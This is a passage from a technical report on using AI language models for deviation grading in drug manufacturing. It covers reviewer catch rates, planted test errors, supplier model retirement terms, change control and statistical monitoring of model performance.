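The effort needed to object also matters. When workers had to supply the correct figure after rejecting an answer, they rejected fewer answers and let more errors through. This problem is worse in many quality systems, where a reviewer can approve a proposal with one click but has to write a justification to change it. The factory could let reviewers flag a grade with one click too, and ask for the reason later.

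*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce people's reliance on wrong advice and sometimes increase their trust in it. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. For a factory, these findings favour showing the original record rather than the model's reasoning. If the draft states that the dryer reached 70 °C, the screen can display the temperature log beside that sentence so the investigator can check it quickly.

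None of these experiments tested a limit on workload, but reviewers need one. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that speed, 1,000 draft reports would take 75 hours. A manager who allows 20 hours for the job limits reviewers to an average of 1.2 minutes per draft, whatever the procedure requires.

Britain's parliamentary human rights committee warned in September 2026 that a person's "mere presence" is not meaningful involvement in an automated decision. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. Drug firms have an advantage because the law already gives the quality unit authority to reject, although it doesn't give the unit more time for review.

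### What a catch rate leaves behind

Suppose the factory's model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss 6, and reviewers who catch 40% miss 18. To leave only 6 errors with the weaker reviewers, the factory would need a model that made only 10.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. The table assumes that they wrongly change 2% of the 970 correct ones.

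| Review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Catches 80% | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Catches 40% | 18 | 19 | 37 |

With these numbers, good reviewers barely improve on the model and weak ones make the results worse. However, the total number of errors doesn't show whether the ratings were too high or too low. If reviewers' mistakes mostly raise a "low" to a "medium", they add some investigation time, but a missed "high" might let a defective batch reach patients. The factory should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

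The factory can check how well reviewers catch errors without measuring the catch rate directly, using records that clause 10.5 would already require. If the model was wrong about 30 times in 1,000 during validation, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors should change at least 24 of every 1,000 outputs. If they changed only five, they caught at most five of the 30 expected errors, or 17%. Either the model has improved greatly since validation or the reviewers are approving almost everything.

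### Planting known errors

To measure the catch rate properly, the factory can plant errors whose correct answers it knows. The number needed for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d around an expected catch rate c is approximately

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / d²

For a catch rate near 80%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 62 planted errors, and a margin of five points requires 246. Planting six errors a month would give the factory a rough estimate in less than a year, as long as the catch rate stays about the same.

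Sixty-two planted errors are enough to estimate one overall catch rate, but too few to tell whether one specialist catches 95% and another 65%, or whether the team catches typing mistakes but misses wrong grades. Suppose the factory plants 50 mistyped numbers and 12 grades that break its procedure, and its reviewers perform like the workers in the study by Beck and colleagues. They would catch about 72% of the errors overall but only 31% of the wrong grades, and a quality manager who saw only the overall rate might find it acceptable. If the factory cares most about serious deviations graded "low", most of the planted errors should be of that type.

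The best source of planted errors is the model's own mistakes from validation, since invented ones may be too obvious. Even these will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because they include only errors that somebody has already found. For example, nobody at Bhandari's client would have known to plant a wrongly graded packaging deviation before learning that the model graded packaging badly.

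The factory also has to keep false information out of its quality records. It can mix old, closed deviations into the reviewer's queue, have the software reveal each one as a test as soon as the reviewer saves a decision, and store the results separately from live records. Staff should know that the factory plants errors, but not which ones. This may make them more careful, which helps as long as the factory keeps planting errors. If it stops after three months, the rate it measured may no longer apply.

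### Judging before seeing the model's grade

Asking specialists to grade first is supposed to keep the model's proposal from shaping their opinion. The best recent test of this had disappointing results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

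Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Even in the first block, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

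The study was small, more than a third of the participants were students, and few real tools decline from 90% to 0% in 40 cases. But the result matters for the tablet factory because its plan so far is almost the same as the study's procedure. The specialist grades first, then sees the model's grade and resolves any difference. As the AI failed, the participants lost accuracy when they revised their answers, although their first answers did not get worse. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI.

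The factory can keep the benefit of the specialist's first grade by limiting how the specialist may revise it. The software could lock that grade and use the model's proposal only to call in a second specialist when the model's grade is higher. If the model's grade is lower, the first grade would stand, so the model's proposal could never lead to a "high" being lowered.

In the factory's test of its classifier, the model graded 94 of 940 lower-risk deviations "high" and caught four high-risk ones that the specialists had missed. The second specialist might have to read as many as 98 disagreements per 1,000 deviations to find those four. After the first few dozen false alarms, that person may start dismissing disagreements too, so the factory should plant some errors among them as well.

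Locked first grades also provide early warning that a model's accuracy is declining. Suppose specialists working alone choose correctly between two answers 75% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The specialists would disagree with the model in 30% of cases. If the model became wrong every time, they would disagree in 75%. The participants in the heart-sound study mostly did not notice the AI's decline, but someone plotting how often their first answers disagreed with the AI's could have seen it quickly.

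Grading without help may also keep the specialists' skills from fading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. If they are right, a catch rate measured in the tool's first month may be higher than any the factory measures later.

### Second reviews and trends

A second specialist can grade a random sample of finished deviations without seeing the model's proposal or the first decision. This catches some errors and can expose poor review, but a sample with no errors is only weak evidence that the first reviewers did well. If 18 errors remain in 1,000 deviations, a sample of 100 has an 85% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If only six remain, the chance is 47%. The factory can get more from the same effort by sampling mainly deviations graded "low", where a wrong grade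 does the most damage.

Trending can reveal faults that no reviewer could see in one record. Each month the factory can compare the share of "high" grades by site, equipment, type of event, language and shift. If 6% of deviations are normally high-risk, a run of 49 without a "high" grade has less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance (0.94⁴⁹). A busy packaging site might record 49 deviations in a few months, but a small one could take years, so for small sites the factory has to rely on testing the model beforehand.

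An unusual trend is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that events were misgraded. Packaging may really have fewer serious events than sterile manufacturing, and comparing 20 groups every month is likely to produce some odd results by chance. To check the grading, someone has to read a sample of the site's original accounts and grade them again.

Software can help find the patterns. Eli Lilly's *Innovation Advancing GMP* (2026) presents a tool that groups similar deviations, colours them by operational area and shows how each group develops over time. An expert can open a group and read the individual records. If a factory added the approved grades to such a display, it would show where two sites had graded the same kind of event differently.

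Schlicker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hospitals. They suggest that organisations and suppliers, which can track many cases and subgroups, may be better placed to find malfunctions than a doctor treating patients under time pressure. In a drug factory, this means someone other than the daily reviewers should be responsible for tracking trends.

### Checking for omissions

A reviewer can question an invented temperature because it appears in the report, but a missing containment step is harder to notice. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the tool's work. That is true in the hardest cases, such as when an agent leaves a relevant past deviation out of its search. But reviewers can find some omissions in a routine report without redoing the work, because factory staff know in advance much of what a good report must contain.

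The investigator can therefore list what the draft should contain before opening it. For the dryer, the list might include the affected batches, how long the temperature stayed too high, what happened to the granules, who was told and whether other dryers use the same sensor. Ordinary software can add to the list anything in the deviation record that is missing from the draft. A fixed checklist would be quicker, but it only catches omissions that somebody anticipated. It should come from the regulations and the factory's own procedures. If Purolea had asked its AI agent to write the checklist, the agent might have left out process validation there too.

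A second AI model can catch additional errors, but it does not reliably catch omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a factory that pooled several models might find more errors but also leave its investigators with a long list of objections to read.

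### Setting the tier by the measured catch rate

When a factory puts a function in a lower tier because a person checks its output, the case for that tier depends on the share of errors the person catches. If nobody has measured that share, the factory is assuming the checks work well enough.

In the factory's ICH Q9 scoring, severity was 5 and probability 2, so the detectability score determined whether the severity model fell above or below the line at 40. The factory could base that score on the lower end of the measured catch rate's range. It might assign a 2 if the lower end is at least 90%, a 3 if it is between 70% and 90%, and a 5 if it is below 70% or the catch rate has not been measured. A catch rate of 80%, give or take 10 points, would then score 3 and bring the total to 30, below the line. A catch rate of 40% would leave the total at 50. These cut-offs are illustrative, and the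 factory would have to justify its own.

The FDA's device guidance is harder to apply because the agency has not stated how reliable a check must be to move a function out of the upper tier. In its restocking example, the agency expects a qualified person to reject the wrong material. If reviewers catch only 80% of a severity model's wrong grades, a safety problem is still foreseeable, so the device maker should probably leave the model in the upper tier and use the reviewers as one of its controls.

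The factory also has to keep the catch rate current. Its procedure could state that if the rate stays below 70% for two quarters in a row, the function returns to the upper tier, with more testing of the model and a second specialist checking every "low" grade until the rate recovers. The factory should measure the rate again sooner if a new reviewer starts, the workload increases or the model changes version, because reviewers who have learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss those of the next.

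## Assessing the supplier and controlling model changes

The company that runs the tablet factory's language model decides when the model changes version, and it may give six months' notice, two weeks' notice or none. Before buying, the factory therefore has to find out what evidence the supplier will provide and what will happen when the model changes. The factory also needs its own procedure for testing each change.

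### What a manufacturer can take from a supplier

The FDA lets a device manufacturer build on a supplier's work instead of repeating it. The manufacturer first reviews the supplier's development practices, validation work and electronic records, then decides what else is needed. Some lower-risk functions may need no further work from the manufacturer.

The manufacturer can review the supplier's ISO certificates and its Service Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls. The manufacturer can ask how the supplier develops and tests software, what security risks it has analysed and which components the software contains. It can check whether the supplier encrypts data, restricts access, keeps a time-stamped trail of changes and can produce complete copies of records.

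The FDA lists on-site audits too, but accepts that an audit may not be feasible or appropriate. The manufacturer can then rely on whatever combination of other information suits the risk. This matters for AI because a large AI company is unlikely to let every small customer inspect it.

Such evidence is more useful for assessing data security than for assessing how well the model works in a particular factory. Encryption protects a deviation record however the factory uses the model, but no certificate shows whether the model follows the factory's grading procedure.

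In one FDA example, a device manufacturer rents cloud software for managing projects and signs a service agreement covering security, data integrity, privacy, availability, change management and business continuity. When an automatic update affects functions the manufacturer has named, the supplier sends a summary of the update with the tests and their results. The manufacturer assesses how the update affects its own use, tests accordingly and keeps a record. It also writes an automated script to test the access controls, which it can rerun after later changes. None of the functions in this example poses a high process risk, so a model that assesses severity would need more assurance.

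### Responsibility stays with the user

In its draft revision of Annex 11, the European Commission states that a drug maker using outside services "remains fully responsible" for meeting the requirements. The American position is fairly similar. The FDA also holds the manufacturer responsible for keeping software in a validated state, and the Commission also lets a firm use a supplier's documents after reviewing them.

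Under the European draft, however, the contract should also set conditions for supplier audits, commit the supplier to help during inspections if asked, and let the firm keep control of its data when it leaves the supplier. It should specify how the supplier releases new versions and whether the firm can test them first. The firm has to check that the supplier's documents cover the version it runs, and be able to explain them from its own site.

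In the talk that McGhee summarised, the Danish inspector Ib Alstrup described an inspection of clinical trial work at a major drug company. Inspectors found that nobody had validated a critical electronic system. The company had accepted its cloud supplier's assurances without proper checks. The supplier then refused to deal with auditors, and the impasse delayed a product's approval by four months.

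The summary names neither company, and the case concerns clinical trials, not manufacturing, but a factory could easily get into the same position. The company had no evidence of its own, so it depended entirely on a supplier with no apparent duty to cooperate. If the company had tested the system for its own use, the supplier's refusal would probably have done less damage.

McGhee says firms must audit their service providers thoroughly, but the draft text accepts "an audit or a thorough assessment", depending on the risk. A firm could therefore use a supplier that won't admit auditors, though it would need good evidence from elsewhere. How to get that evidence for AI is unsettled. EMA asked the experts at its 2026 workshop how firms could preserve supplier qualification, independent audits and visibility of changes when an AI model runs in a third party's cloud.

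### Notice and retirement at AI companies

AI companies publish terms for withdrawing old models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the corresponding pages from OpenAI, Google, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service. The Google Cloud and Microsoft terms date from May 2026, and the rest from October to December 2026.

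| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models and three for specialised ones; previews may get two weeks | They fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
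| Google, Gemini API | Varies; from none to about a month for three recent models | Often, a newer model answers them | Gemini 3.7 Flash: released on 13 August 2026, replaced on 8 October |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | They fail | Gemini 2.0 Flash: released in February 2025, retirement set for June 2026 |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; retirement usually 18 months after launch | Microsoft upgrades standard deployments unless the customer has switched this off | Some GPT-4o deployments became GPT-5.1 after 31 March 2026 |

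Google's practice is the hardest to reconcile with a validated state. A factory that started validating Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day of its release would have had eight weeks before Google began sending the factory's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old model name still worked, so the factory would not have seen an error. Google's release notes announced the change on the day it took effect.

Other Gemini customers got a little more warning. In September, Google said it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements. Google will replace Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, with another model on 15 December, after two weeks' notice.

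For quality work, a failed request is safer than an answer from an untested model. The failure interrupts production, but nobody mistakes the new model's grade for the old one's. Microsoft's customers can choose this outcome by switching off automatic upgrades, so the deployment stops working when the model is retired.

The factory also has to record which service it uses, because Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sets its own. A customer pointed out in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that one Google page listed no shutdown date for a model while another gave 20 October 2026.

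Suppliers can change their notice periods. In an older copy of *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, compared with 60 days now. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with three months' notice, the period for specialised variants, although neither model appears to be one. A quality unit that depends on a notice period should have it written into the contract.

Customers are losing some technical controls as well. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects the settings that control sampling, and Google deprecated the same settings in July. A factory using their newest models therefore can't rely on turning sampling off to make answers more repeatable. OpenAI stopped supporting stored prompts on 30 November and made its evaluation dashboard read-only. Test cases and instructions are quality records, so the factory should keep the master copies in its own system.

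### What the quality unit would still lack

Of these suppliers, only Microsoft states in its retirement terms that a released model's weights (its trained parameters) stay fixed and that security patches do not affect outputs. The quality unit should ask the others for the same commitment, and ask every supplier about filters and default settings that can change an answer without changing the weights.

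Besides notice periods, the contract has to establish how long the supplier keeps deviation records, who can read them, whether the supplier trains models on them and what an auditor may see. A SOC report can provide evidence on some of these points. A system card, in which an AI company reports its own tests of a model's abilities and safety, can point to weaknesses worth testing. Neither provides evidence of how well the model grades deviations, and Anthropic's deployment guide for life-sciences companies doesn't either.

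The factory also cannot count on being able to use a model after it is retired. If a recall two years later raises questions about a "low" grade, investigators will have the logged answer but may be unable to rerun the case. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again, but has not said when. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model in some cases. A factory that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers can keep that version for as long as it likes, but must handle the security, hardware and maintenance itself.

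Many factories will buy deviation software with a model already built in and have no contract with the AI company. The software supplier might not notice if the AI company replaces the model without notice. The factory should require the supplier to name the model and service, pass on every notice from the AI company, and never accept an automatic upgrade without telling its customers.

### Changes that may need a retest

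Under clause 10.1 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22, the firm must put the tested model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before use. It must document every later change, decide whether to retest and justify any decision not to. Clause 10.2 requires configuration control, including effective ways to detect unauthorised changes. The factory can use the same procedure for its language model, even in non-critical work.

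That procedure can easily be too narrow. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* describes a company whose procedure covered software updates but not security patches, hardware defects, user accounts or changes to the test system. A factory whose procedure addressed only new model versions would have similar gaps.

In the table, a full retest repeats the whole test plan. A partial retest covers the affected subgroups and all serious cases. The choices are illustrative.

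| Change | How the factory can detect it | Function not high risk | High-risk function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier's notice; version recorded in the log; daily test cases | Partial | Full |
| Hidden settings, such as the supplier's filters | Daily test cases; unusual refusals, delays or answer lengths | Partial if results shift | Full if results shift |
| The factory's instructions to the model | Version control; few people with editing rights | Partial | Full |
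| Retrieved documents | Alert when somebody revises or adds a procedure | A few questions about that document | Partial |
| Guardrails | Version control; monthly count of blocked requests | Examples it should block and allow | The same, plus all serious cases |
| The factory's own process | A question about AI tools on every change form | Partial | Partial for a new machine; full for a new grading procedure |

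A problem with retrieved documents can look like a problem with the model. In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, the consultant Kayla Britt describes an AI agent that reviews batch records and checks a process limit against a document that is current and approved but is for the wrong strength of the product. The result falls within the wrong limit, so the agent does not send the record to quality staff. Replacing the model might not prevent a repeat, because the factory has to control which document the agent can use for each product.

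Changes to hidden settings are the hardest to detect. The factory can run a fixed set of old deviations through the tool every day and compare the grades with earlier ones. If a hidden change altered 4% of grades, a set of 30 would have about a 71% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.96³⁰), and a set of 70 would have a 94% chance. A language model's grades also vary when the settings stay the same, so the factory first has to learn how many of the 70 differ on an ordinary day.

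### An update tested on 400 cases

When a supplier announces a new version, the factory can run both versions on the same 400 deviations. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 360 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 23 |

The old version got 372 right and the new one 365. As in the comparison of the classifier with the specialists, only the 17 cases that one version got right and the other got wrong matter. If the versions were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, would be

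p = 2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

where C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 cases out of 17. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. By the usual 5% standard, the factory has not shown an overall decline.

The result doesn't rule out a decline either. An approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from 3.8 percentage points worse to 0.3 points better. If the factory had required beforehand that the test rule out a drop of more than three points, this update would have failed. If 800 cases had shown the same pattern, with 24 newly wrong and 10 newly right, p would be about 0.02.

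Somebody has to read the 12 newly wrong cases, whatever the value of p. Perhaps nine are low-risk deviations that the new version grades "medium", which adds some investigation time. Two are medium-risk deviations graded "low", and the last is a high-risk deviation graded "low". If the acceptance criteria allow no new misses of that last kind, this one case blocks the update, despite the five newly correct grades on minor events. The decision would be harder if one of those five were a serious deviation that the old version had missed, because keeping the old version would then mean continuing to miss deviations like it.

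Before drawing conclusions, the factory should run the old version on the 400 cases a second time. If the two runs of the old version differ in ten cases, ordinary variation may explain much of the difference between versions. Repeating the 12 cases several times will also show which errors recur.

It can be sensible for the quality manager to reword the instructions until the tool catches the deviation it missed, but the factory then needs fresh cases for the final check. It should also replace some of the 400 cases every year, since staff who have worked through several updates will know the old ones too well.

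### Monitoring performance and inputs

Between updates, clause 10.3 calls for regularly monitoring the metrics used in testing. Clause 10.4 calls for monitoring whether inputs remain within the intended use, with metrics for drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives or in how well it performs.

Britt recommends establishing a baseline failure rate for each type of failure and class of input before use, so that investigators can distinguish ordinary variation from a fault with a particular cause. The idea comes from Walter Shewhart's control charts of 1931, which manufacturers already use for their processes.

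The tablet factory could chart how often the model disagrees with the specialists' locked first grades. Suppose the model and specialists normally disagree on 10% of deviations, and the factory plots a point for every 100 deviations. The usual upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, would be 19%. If disagreement jumped to 30%, the next point would almost certainly exceed the limit. If it rose only to 15%, each point would have about an 11% chance of exceeding it. The factory would then need nine or ten points on average to detect the change, which would take nearly three years at about 330 deviations a year.

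At a small factory, monitoring live work can therefore catch a collapse in the tool's performance, but not a slight decline. The daily test cases help to detect smaller declines and to locate faults. If the grades for the test cases stay the same while disagreement in live work rises, the model has probably not changed. The cause is more likely to be new kinds of deviation or a change in how the specialists grade.

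A change in inputs can raise the error rate even when the model stays the same. In the earlier example, translated accounts made up 5% of the total and the overall error rate was 2.5%. If the factory hired more Portuguese-speaking operators and the share rose to 20%, the error rate would rise to 4% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%). A monthly count of accounts by site, language, equipment and type of fault would show the shift before anyone had confirmed a wrong grade. Reviewers can check the logs for unlisted uses at the same time.

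### Fallback when a version is retired

Sixty days is a short time to run a full retest, examine the errors and get the quality unit's approval. For Claude Opus 4.5, that period includes Christmas. Device makers that must also give the FDA a 30-day notice of the change have only about 30 days for testing, with little room for a second attempt.

The factory can gain time by testing new versions when they come out instead of waiting for the old one's retirement notice. When Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Opus 4.5, the recommended replacement was already available. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, to avoid directing customers to a model that may soon be outdated.

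OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model faster for safety, security or compliance reasons, so the factory still needs a fallback it can use without notice. For severity grading, the simplest fallback is for the specialists to work without the model. They already grade every deviation first, so the factory would lose a second opinion but could carry on. A small classifier on the factory's own servers, or a second supplier's model that has passed the same tests, could replace that opinion. For report drafting, investigators can return to the old template. The procedure should forbid switching to an untested version just because the tested one is no longer available.

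The manual fallback needs occasional practice. A factory that cut its specialist team because the model performed well could have nobody with time to grade 330 deviations a year by hand.

### Predetermined change control plans

Companies that sell AI as part of a medical device also have to manage updates, and can do so through the FDA's predetermined change control plans. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new marketing submission, provided it follows the plan.

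These plans do not cover software used inside the quality system, but the tablet factory could borrow the format. Its quality unit, rather than the FDA, would approve the plan. For the severity model, the plan might allow rewording of the instructions, new documents in the search library and a yearly retraining of the classifier. The factory would test each change on the 400 cases and a smaller fresh set. To pass, a change would have to cause no new misses of high-risk deviations, and the results would have to rule out a drop of more than three points. A change that failed would go through ordinary change control. The factory would still record and evaluate every change, as clause 10.1 requires.

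The plan format suits changes the factory makes itself better than changes its supplier makes. A device company can describe its next update because it will build it, but the factory can't describe what an AI company will change next year. A plan that allowed "any later version" would mean approving versions nobody had seen.

The factory should settle the test, the pass mark and the fallback before the supplier's notice arrives, because a manager three weeks from a shutdown will find it much easier to decide that one missed deviation is acceptable.
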